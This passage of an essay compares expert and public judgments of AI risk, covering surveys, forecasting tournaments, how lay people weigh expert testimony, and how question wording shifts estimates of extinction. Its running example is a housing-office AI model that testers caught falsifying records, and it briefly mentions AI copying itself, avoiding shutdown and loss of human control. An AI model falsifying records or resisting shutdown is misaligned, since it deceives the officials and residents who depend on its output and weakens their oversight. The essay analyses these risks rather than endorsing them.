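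The public seems to expect slower AI progress than experts do, and also a greater danger of losing control. This apparent tension may arise only because the two sets of answers came from different people in different countries. But one person could consistently hold both views if they think people will put mediocre systems in charge of things those systems should not run.

The groups also rated harm differently, and the public's ratings were not always higher. The public gave self-driving cars a risk rating of 36, while the experts gave them −11. But the experts saw more risk than the public did in AI that knows everything about them (74 versus 61) and in AI that divides society (58 versus 47).

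People who agree about the size of a risk and a benefit may still weigh them differently. Brauner and colleagues estimated the weights by regression, a method that finds the formula that best predicts one rating from others. In the preprint, benefit counted about twice as much as risk in the public's overall verdicts and about three times as much in the experts'. A simplified version of the formula is

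value = benefit − weight × risk,

where the weight on risk is one-half for the public and one-third for the experts. Take a scenario that everyone rates at 0.2 for benefit and 0.5 for risk, on a scale from −1 to +1. The public's value is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the experts' value is 0.2 − 0.17 = +0.03. Both groups agree about what the technology would do, but the public rejects it and the experts accept it.

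That is possible in principle, but it does not explain the gap in this study. The simplified formula omits the constant in each regression, which is the verdict a group tends to give when it rates both risk and benefit as neutral. The constant was −0.10 for the experts and −0.04 for the public. With the constants and exact weights restored, the same scenario scores −0.07 for the experts and −0.08 for the public, so the reversal disappears.

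The average gap in overall value comes from how the two groups rated risk and benefit, not from how they weighed them. The experts' full equation gives −0.20 for the public's average ratings, the same value as the public's own equation, so experts who saw as much risk and as little benefit as the public did would have been just as negative. About three-quarters of the gap comes from the ratings of benefit. The public was less convinced than the experts that these technologies would be useful, and this mattered more than its greater fear of them, so a campaign to reassure people that AI is safe would not address most of the disagreement.

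This calculation uses only averages, so it can't show what caused the ratings. People who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit, and this correlation was stronger in the public sample (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30). If a general dislike of AI raises people's risk ratings and lowers their benefit ratings, as the affect heuristic suggests, dividing the gap into separate risk and benefit parts is somewhat artificial.

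### What people mean by "risk", and who expects to gain

Brauner and colleagues asked how risky each scenario would be for the participant personally. Both experts and the public rated AI destroying humanity as less risky than AI supervising their private lives (31 versus 65 for experts, and 42 versus 67 for the public). Participants presumably rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, not because they thought it would harm them less, so the risk ratings already include some of the disagreement about forecasts. The researchers also asked about harm to society as a whole, but left those answers out of the analysis because they closely followed the personal ratings.

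Toxicology has a clearer example of two groups using the same word differently. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992) compared 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists consider any substance poisonous at a high enough dose and harmless at a low enough one, while the public tended to think of a chemical as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer, and 30% did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10 million was too small to worry about.

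A resident on the housing panel could react to the altered records in the same way. The testers would quote a rate, and the resident would say that the model falsifies records. That reasoning is a mistake with a chemical but may not be with an AI model, because even one falsified record can indicate what the model would do in situations the testers never tried.

Experts and the public differed most in Pew's survey on how AI would affect them personally. Among experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them, compared with 24% of the public. Another 43% of the public expected harm, and 33% were unsure. This disagreement might not mean that anyone is mistaken, since an engineer who builds AI models may well gain from them and someone who answers phones for a living may well not.

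In the German study, the experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs. Both groups rated the risk about the same, but the experts gave this outcome a value of +3, while the public gave it −34. Personal prospects might also explain this difference, as the experts were less worried about their own careers. They rated the risk of AI threatening their professional future at −13, compared with the public's +15.

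Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar divide over whether companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Among 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 64% were against this and 31% were in favour, compared with 4% in favour among 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help practitioners' careers while the resulting products threaten other people's jobs. Practitioners may also know better than the public what licensing all that material would involve.

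### Experts who disagree with one another

The word "expert" covers a wide range of people in these surveys. Brauner and colleagues recruited their experts through their own academic networks and by emailing people who had recently published. Only 57 of the 119 recruits called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while the other 62 said they were well informed or had basic knowledge.

Even experts in building AI may know little about the arguments over its long-term dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or didn't know what it meant. The term refers to the idea that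 AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off, and many arguments about losing control of AI depend on it.

People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field concluded that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not having read the research. That could be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read the research. Field also had participants read a short text, which in most cases argued for taking the dangers seriously, and it had no clear effect on their opinions. Vocabulary is also not a very good test of competence, since by the same measure 43% of these experts were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard term in machine-learning theory.

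Opinions differed more sharply between professions. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Industry professionals averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, but safety researchers averaged only 1.57. At most about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from the same fellowship programme as Field, so their exact average means little. The difference is still larger than most of the gaps between experts and the public in the German study, after adjusting for the different scales.

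In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own, and ran three rounds from September to November 2025. The specialists estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments did nothing new about it. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, falling to 12% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

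These figures should be read with caution. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so a participant could give a high probability without expecting mass death. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and people could nominate themselves for this one through a public form. Participants rated only the risks in their own areas, where they may be even more worried. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

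The specialists also disagreed about what to worry about. Each could name three top concerns from a list of 24 risks. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was named by 26.8% of them, compared with the roughly 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random. They differed most about the worst outcomes. Most expected substantial harm on average, but they gave very different probabilities of catastrophe, especially for risks without a historical record, such as AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

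### Employers and opinions

Experts' opinions can also vary with who employs them. Neil and colleagues found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. Industry toxicologists and the public also apparently judged animal tests partly by their results. Industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than other toxicologists in animal tests as a guide to effects on people, but they tended to have less confidence than the others when a test was said to show that a chemical caused cancer. The public trusted animal tests much more when they pointed to cancer.

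Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, found a similar difference between industry and academia among 312 British toxicologists, and reported that a Canadian survey had found one too. They called it an affiliation bias, but none of these surveys shows that working for industry changes anyone's mind. People who think chemicals are mostly harmless may be more willing to work for a chemical company. They may also learn things there that outsiders don't know.

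AI experts showed a similar pattern in Pew's survey. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the industry experts' greater confidence seems to be mainly in companies like their own, rather than a sign that they are more trusting in general. They could be right, since they see more of what those companies do. But a council deciding whether to trust a company should hear from some experts whom the company doesn't pay.

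### How selection changes the size and direction of the gap

Because experts differ so much, the gap between experts and the public depends on who is in each sample. In Field's survey, average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Field did not survey the public, but suppose the public's average were 2.5. A panel of academics would then look less worried than the public, and a panel of safety researchers would look more worried, though either could truthfully be called a panel of AI experts. So could a panel that mixed the two groups, which would go from looking less worried than the public to more worried once safety researchers made up about 45% of it, even if no member's views changed.

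The shortage of women in Pew's expert sample accounts for only five or six points of the 36-point gap between experts and the public. Pew found that 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. The figure was 53% among male experts and 30% among female experts, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall expert figure would have been about 42%.

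How experts are recruited can matter far more. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, but 51% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners expected its future effect on society to be negative. The questions were different, and the practitioners were mostly Europeans recruited in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts. Even so, reading only one of these surveys would give a badly mistaken idea of how much experts agree. The public was more negative than the practitioners here too, at 77%, so in this case the choice of experts changed the experts' majority view but not which group was more negative.

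The results also depend on which lay people are surveyed. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, a gap of 39 points. The gap was only about 16 points in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive effect. The public probably did not become more hopeful between the surveys, because other polls show attitudes getting worse over that period. Question wording may explain part of the difference between the two public samples. The institute's lay participants had also agreed to answer detailed forecasting questions about AI, which most people would probably decline to do.

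The city council will face the same problem when it chooses witnesses for its panel. The company's engineers, the outside testers and an academic who studies loss of control could all appear as experts, and residents would hear a different expert view depending on which of them came. The council could at least tell residents what each witness has studied, who pays them and who chose them. It could also ask the witnesses to answer the same few questions separately before the hearing, so that residents see how far the experts disagree before anyone summarizes their views.

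## Whether experts judge long-term risks more accurately

Psychologists had compared experts' and lay people's judgments of risk in only nine studies when Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed them in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*. The review found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. When witnesses disagree in front of the housing panel, the residents will probably still assume that any of the experts is closer to the truth than they are.

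The finding about accuracy is less damning than it sounds, because only one of the nine studies checked answers against the true figures. In that study, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared ratings of 30 hazards. The experts' risk ratings correlated at 0.92 with yearly deaths, and the lay groups' ratings at between 0.50 and 0.62. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) explained in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that this was a poor test, because it had only 15 experts and the instructions did not make it clear to the lay groups that death rates were the standard. The experts are also unlikely to have had professional knowledge of all the hazards, which ranged from spray cans to mountain climbing.

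Most of the other studies found that experts saw less risk than the public. Rowe and Wright objected that the two groups also differed in social and demographic traits known to affect risk judgments. In the survey by Flynn and colleagues, white men saw much less risk than white women did, so if a study's experts are mostly white men, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from expertise. The review therefore mainly showed that researchers had assumed, without good evidence, that experts judge risks better.

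### A test on insurance underwriters

*An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) set up a fairer comparison between life insurance underwriters and university students. Both groups estimated how likely people were to die of various conditions, and how likely each condition was to kill someone who had it. The chief underwriter said that making the second judgment was the essence of his daily work.

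The underwriters were only slightly more accurate than the students. They were better at judging how many times deadlier one condition was than another, but no better at estimating the probabilities directly. Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order, but overestimated the chances of dying and underestimated the differences between conditions.

In their 2009 chapter, Wright and colleagues blamed the way underwriters learn their trade. Senior underwriters grade juniors on how closely their judgments match the seniors' own. Evidence of whether those judgments were right comes late, if at all. For example, an applicant whom the company should have turned down may die 20 years into a 25-year policy. Underwriters can therefore spend their whole careers learning to agree with each other without becoming more accurate.

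### What makes a judgment learnable

Learnability is the degree to which a field gives its judges the data and feedback they need to become accurate. Two of the same psychologists, Bolger and Wright, had earlier reviewed studies of expert judgment and found that experts performed well in six and poorly in nine. They concluded that experts do well when the task is learnable, falls within their professional experience and lets them answer in terms they normally use. Otherwise they tend to do about as well as novices.

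Weather forecasters meet all of these conditions. They have a great deal of data, state probabilities every day, and soon find out what happened. Their calibration is excellent. When they put the chance of rain at 70%, it rains on about 70% of those days. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and another gives 50%, counting the rainy days will show whether the total is closer to 70 or 50, and so whose forecasts to use.

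Forecasters also cannot change the weather, so the outcome is a fair test of their forecasts. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn described a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. When they tip badly, he concludes that he is a good judge of customers. A warning about AI, by contrast, can prevent the outcome it predicts. If a company adds safeguards after a warning and no disaster follows, the people who gave the warning can say that it worked, while their critics can say that there was never any danger.

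Feedback doesn't improve people's judgment if they ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but they were no better calibrated than lay people about how often particular hands come up, apparently because they had no reason to keep track. Very rare hazards may provide no feedback at all. Wright and colleagues suggest that this is true of major nuclear accidents, and they give "mad cow disease" as a case where experts predicted badly. In the early 1990s, British politicians picked out expert predictions that would reassure people about eating beef, but those predictions were a poor guide to the later deaths.

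Testers can learn how often the housing model alters records in tests at least as well as forecasters can learn to predict the weather, because they can run the model another thousand times tomorrow. An audit of the files could show how often it does so in the office. But no city has yet relied on such models for as long as 20 years, so nobody has been able to learn how often that much reliance leaves officials unable to overrule them.

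Mizrahi is much more critical of experts in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that they have much the same biases as novices and that appeals to their opinion are therefore weak. This is hard to reconcile with the example of the weather forecasters. Mizrahi also overlooks that experts can reach unfamiliar conclusions from familiar knowledge. Molina and Rowland had never seen a gas thin the ozone layer, but they could draw on chemistry that others had tested. Arguments about losing control of AI have fewer tested findings to build on, although experiments on current models are adding some.

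### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get careful forecasts of unprecedented events. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then debated in separate online teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams and forecast again.

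Paying people for accuracy about 2100 is difficult. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that feedback is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They also offered prizes for good written explanations.

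Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |

Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, so the 3% is the median of a fairly small group. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One suspected that the experts willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

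Even waiting until 2100 would hardly show which group was right. If the true chance of extinction is 3%, humanity survives with probability 0.97, and if it is 0.38%, with probability 0.9962. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely to be correct, and who then saw humanity survive, should end up giving the superforecasters' figure a probability of

0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%.

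That is almost no progress for 78 years of waiting, and if humanity died out instead, there would be nobody to score the forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, especially when no outcome will show whether they were right. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Some participants instead attributed the lack of persuasion to slow replies in comment threads, hastily written notes and teams made up mostly of anonymous usernames.

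Participants who did better on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, tended to give lower estimates. The median probability given for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. However, that group of experts contained only five people. Superforecasters are also a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, and they beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Skill at predicting colleagues' answers may have little to do with skill at judging AI.

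Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity.

### Scoring the near-term forecasts

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public, who had answered a separate survey, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This gap is far larger than the one between underwriters and students, but some of it may come from the participants' months of reading and debate, which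 the public did not have.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Always predicting no catastrophe would likewise be correct until the first catastrophe happened, so the rule is a bad model for judging catastrophic risks.

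Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts' probability was two to four times as high on each of the four. This is decent evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, though the four results partly reflect a single surprise, how fast language models improved.

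The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100, hoping that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Knowing who made good forecasts about 2024 therefore does little to help a lay person choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

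More recent forecasts of AI progress show a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

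Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. Researchers who build AI made no better forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

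Todd's review does not establish that company leaders are the best guides. It is informal and covers a single period in which progress sped up, so anyone who habitually makes bold predictions would look good in it. Bold forecasters also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that progress on its measurable parts was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

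Faster progress than expected is only weak evidence that the people who worry most about AI are right. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same date, so most of the disagreement must have been about what would happen after such systems arrived.

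### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes 11 "concerned" participants, all of them experts, and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. They forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. Over eight weeks the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to outside events, saying that policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

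Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case does not explain their disagreement. Both also gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming humans in nearly all economically important work by 2100. But the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

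Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts, on average, only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory did, so it would be worth asking them again after the break-ins of 2026.

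The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being in that time. They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. A policymaker who heard only the figures for 2100 would think the sceptics saw almost no danger.

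### Choosing whom to believe

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without being able to check what either says. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a more detailed checklist for anyone with a high-school education and access to the web. She says lay people should ask whether the people testifying are experts in the right field, are honest, and answer criticism, and whether the trustworthy ones agree.

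Novices usually cannot judge the technical steps in an argument, but Goldman thought they could notice if one expert kept answering objections and the other never did. Anderson has a similar test for people who repeat a claim after someone has refuted it. This test should work well in the housing hearing. If the company's engineer says that the model never alters records, a tester produces a log of it doing so, and the engineer only repeats the claim, the residents have reason to trust the engineer less. The test is less useful in the argument over extinction, where both sides answer each other at length. Goldman also warned that a polished debater can look better informed than a real expert.

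Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they get their opinions from one another. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a resident starts out undecided. One expert's "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. If the other expert independently says yes too, the odds become 16 to 1, but if she always copies the first, they stay at 4 to 1. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. AI experts are more independent than that, but many belong to the same social circles. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI causing extinction. Superforecasters are also a small community and may share assumptions too.

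Credentials help identify good judges of long-term AI risk only if they certify relevant knowledge. Anderson ranks people from laypeople up to the leaders of a field, and puts scientists with doctorates in other fields near the bottom. A professor of machine learning would rank at or near the top on how to train a model, but may know little about the long-term risks, as Field's survey suggested. There is no established degree in long-term AI risk, and the people who might award one disagree about which methods are sound.

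Evidence of bias is easy to find, but it is hard to use in deciding whom to believe. An engineer whose salary depends on selling the housing model has an obvious conflict of interest. But Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff helped recruit the concerned side. When the head of an AI company warns of catastrophe, listeners can take the warning as credible because it goes against the company's interest, or as an advertisement for how powerful its product is. If residents ignored everyone with something to gain, they would have few sources left.

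Anderson also distrusts people who avoid peer review, refuse without good reason to share data, or go to the press before making their case to other experts. Applying these criteria strictly to AI would exclude much useful work, because companies and independent researchers often publish on their own websites long before any journal could respond. A better test is whether they share enough data for others to check their results.

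Track records are the easiest thing for a lay person to check, because anyone may later be able to look up the outcome of a forecast that nobody outside the field could assess when it was made. The council could ask every witness what they predicted two years ago. That would help with questions about the next version of the model, but the tournament results suggest it would not help much with questions about 2100.

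Anderson advises lay people to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts, and to suspend judgment until there is one. Climate change has a clear consensus. A literature survey she cites found that 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, while the rest took no position and none rejected it. Long-term AI risk has no such consensus, and estimates from groups of serious people differ by an order of magnitude. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices can settle disputes between experts at all. But a council has to approve or reject the housing model, and treating the risks as zero would not be suspending judgment about them.

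### How far to defer

Lay stakeholders should defer strongly to measured technical facts. The residents' impressions can't show how often the model altered records in testing, so they should accept the testers' figure of 3 in 1,000 unless someone finds a fault in the tests. They can still ask how many runs the figure came from, because that affects how precise it is. If it came from 3 alterations in 1,000 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9 per 1,000. With 30 alterations in 10,000 runs, the range would shrink to between 2 and 4 per 1,000.

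Experts' forecasts for the next few years deserve less weight. Experts were clearly more accurate than the educated public on these questions, but they were often less accurate than a trend line, and they usually underestimated how fast AI would progress. If the company's engineers predict how the next version of the model will behave, the residents should ask to see the trend over previous versions as well as the engineers' past predictions.

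Nobody has shown enough accuracy in forecasting unprecedented events decades away for their estimates to be taken on trust. This is not a reason to defer to the public, who have had no better feedback and did worse on the questions that could be scored. Experts can still explain how a city might lose the ability to overrule its models and which early signs to watch for. Their estimates are best treated as a range that informed people find believable, and the council should check whether its decision would change within that range. If it would demand the same safeguards at 0.38% as at 3%, it does not need to know which group is right.

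## Asking about very small probabilities and distant futures

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

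With 8 billion people alive, the answer that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction implies 160 million expected deaths, while the answer of 1 in 30 million implies about 270. A government that judged risks by expected deaths would treat AI as an emergency on the first answer and could ignore it on the second.

The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in any 78-year period is roughly 1 in 13,000. The graduates' first answer for extinction from any cause was over 600 times higher than that, and their second, 1 in 15 million, was over 1,000 times lower. Humans are not a typical mammal, since they live almost everywhere and have built nuclear weapons, but it would take a good argument to justify an estimate as low as the second.

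### Two changes at once

The follow-up survey used a new answer format and also added the examples, so nobody can tell which of the two lowered the estimates. The institute had results for only two of the four possible combinations:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | not asked |
| Answer as 1 in X | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

The format could plausibly matter. People mostly see percentages in contexts such as election forecasts, where the numbers are fairly large, and they see odds in lotteries. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people also tend to see "a 5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20", so someone with a given level of worry would choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. That would push the answers in the right direction, but it is hard to believe that it could lower them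 750,000-fold on its own.

There is some direct evidence that the examples mattered. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further follow-up to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people gave the lowest number left. Karger thought these people might be badly miscalibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low.

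A better experiment would randomly assign new participants to all four combinations. If people who answered in odds without seeing examples still gave about 5%, the examples would explain the drop. Another group could see only common events, such as rolling a six, to test whether any list of examples lowers the answers or only one that includes very rare events. Participants should also estimate some risks with known frequencies, such as death from a bee sting, to show which method makes people more accurate. Karger said that an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, had found that some methods did better than others, but it had only a few hundred participants at that point.

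The institute had not yet tried the odds format and examples on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. The experts' median of 3% for extinction from AI, and the superforecasters' 0.38%, might therefore also depend on how the tournament asked the question. The effect is probably smaller for people who had already thought about the question or who regularly work with probabilities. But it was so large among the graduates that even a much weaker effect would matter.

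### Answers made up on the spot

Most people don't have a probability of human extinction in mind before they take a survey about it, so they construct an answer from whatever is available, including the question itself. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect called anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what share of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

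The answer options can act as an anchor too. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the options started at "up to half an hour", about 16% reported more than two and a half hours. When they started at "up to two and a half hours", about 38% did. People apparently took the middle of the scale as normal and placed themselves relative to it. People know less about the year 2100 than about their own viewing habits, so the options can change their answers about it too.

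A recent AI survey may have had this problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event chose from ranges of probability. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a very similar question and let them type any number, the median was 5%. The ranges are only one possible reason for the gap. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime.

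Instructions can also leave people without a way to express a very small probability. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI might come to have experiences of its own, told participants what 0%, 50% and 100% meant, defining 0% as certainty that something would never occur. A participant who thinks an event is possible but extremely unlikely can't truthfully answer 0%, and may settle for 1%, the next whole number, even if their actual estimate is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times smaller.

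Experienced officials have the same difficulty. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. Asked whether she meant there was no chance of it, she said it was "not zero" and suggested perhaps 15%, five times the AI experts' median in the tournament. She may have meant "fairly unlikely", in which case using 15% in a cost-benefit calculation would badly misrepresent her.

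Careless answers near the bottom of a scale also tend to push estimates up, since nobody can go below zero. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* discusses this as an "end-of-scale effect". Suppose 99 people correctly give a risk as 1 in 10,000 and one person types 50% by mistake. The average is then about 0.5%, more than 50 times too high, although the median is still 1 in 10,000. But the graduates' 5% was a median, so a few careless answers can't explain it.

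People also often pay little attention to the number of victims. In a 1992 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Participants may have pictured a single bird covered in oil and offered money to relieve the feeling this caused. Economists have since found that answers to better-designed surveys do vary with scale, but often by much less than the numbers do. People may express similar concern about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills everybody, because they think of both as terrible.

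Some respondents have no view but answer anyway. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the question explicitly allowed them to say they had none. A council should offer the 24 residents that option too, and report how many chose it. Some people with real but hesitant opinions will also choose it, so the council shouldn't treat it as indifference.

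### How far better questions help

A comparison ladder shows risks in order of size, with a familiar event on each rung. The rungs usually go down by a factor of ten, so a person can point to 1 in 100,000 as easily as to 1 in 10. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (2001), Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham asked Americans how much they would pay to reduce their risk of dying in a car crash. People without a visual aid offered similar amounts for a small reduction and a large one. Those who saw a ladder, or a field of dots with some marked, offered more for the large reduction.

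That is good evidence that ladders help people understand a risk whose size researchers already know. It is weaker evidence that ladders can be used to get estimates of an unknown risk, because the institute's follow-up suggests that some people simply choose the bottom rung. Researchers could give different groups ladders with different bottom rungs. If the answers move with the bottom rung, the survey shows only that people think the risk is very low.

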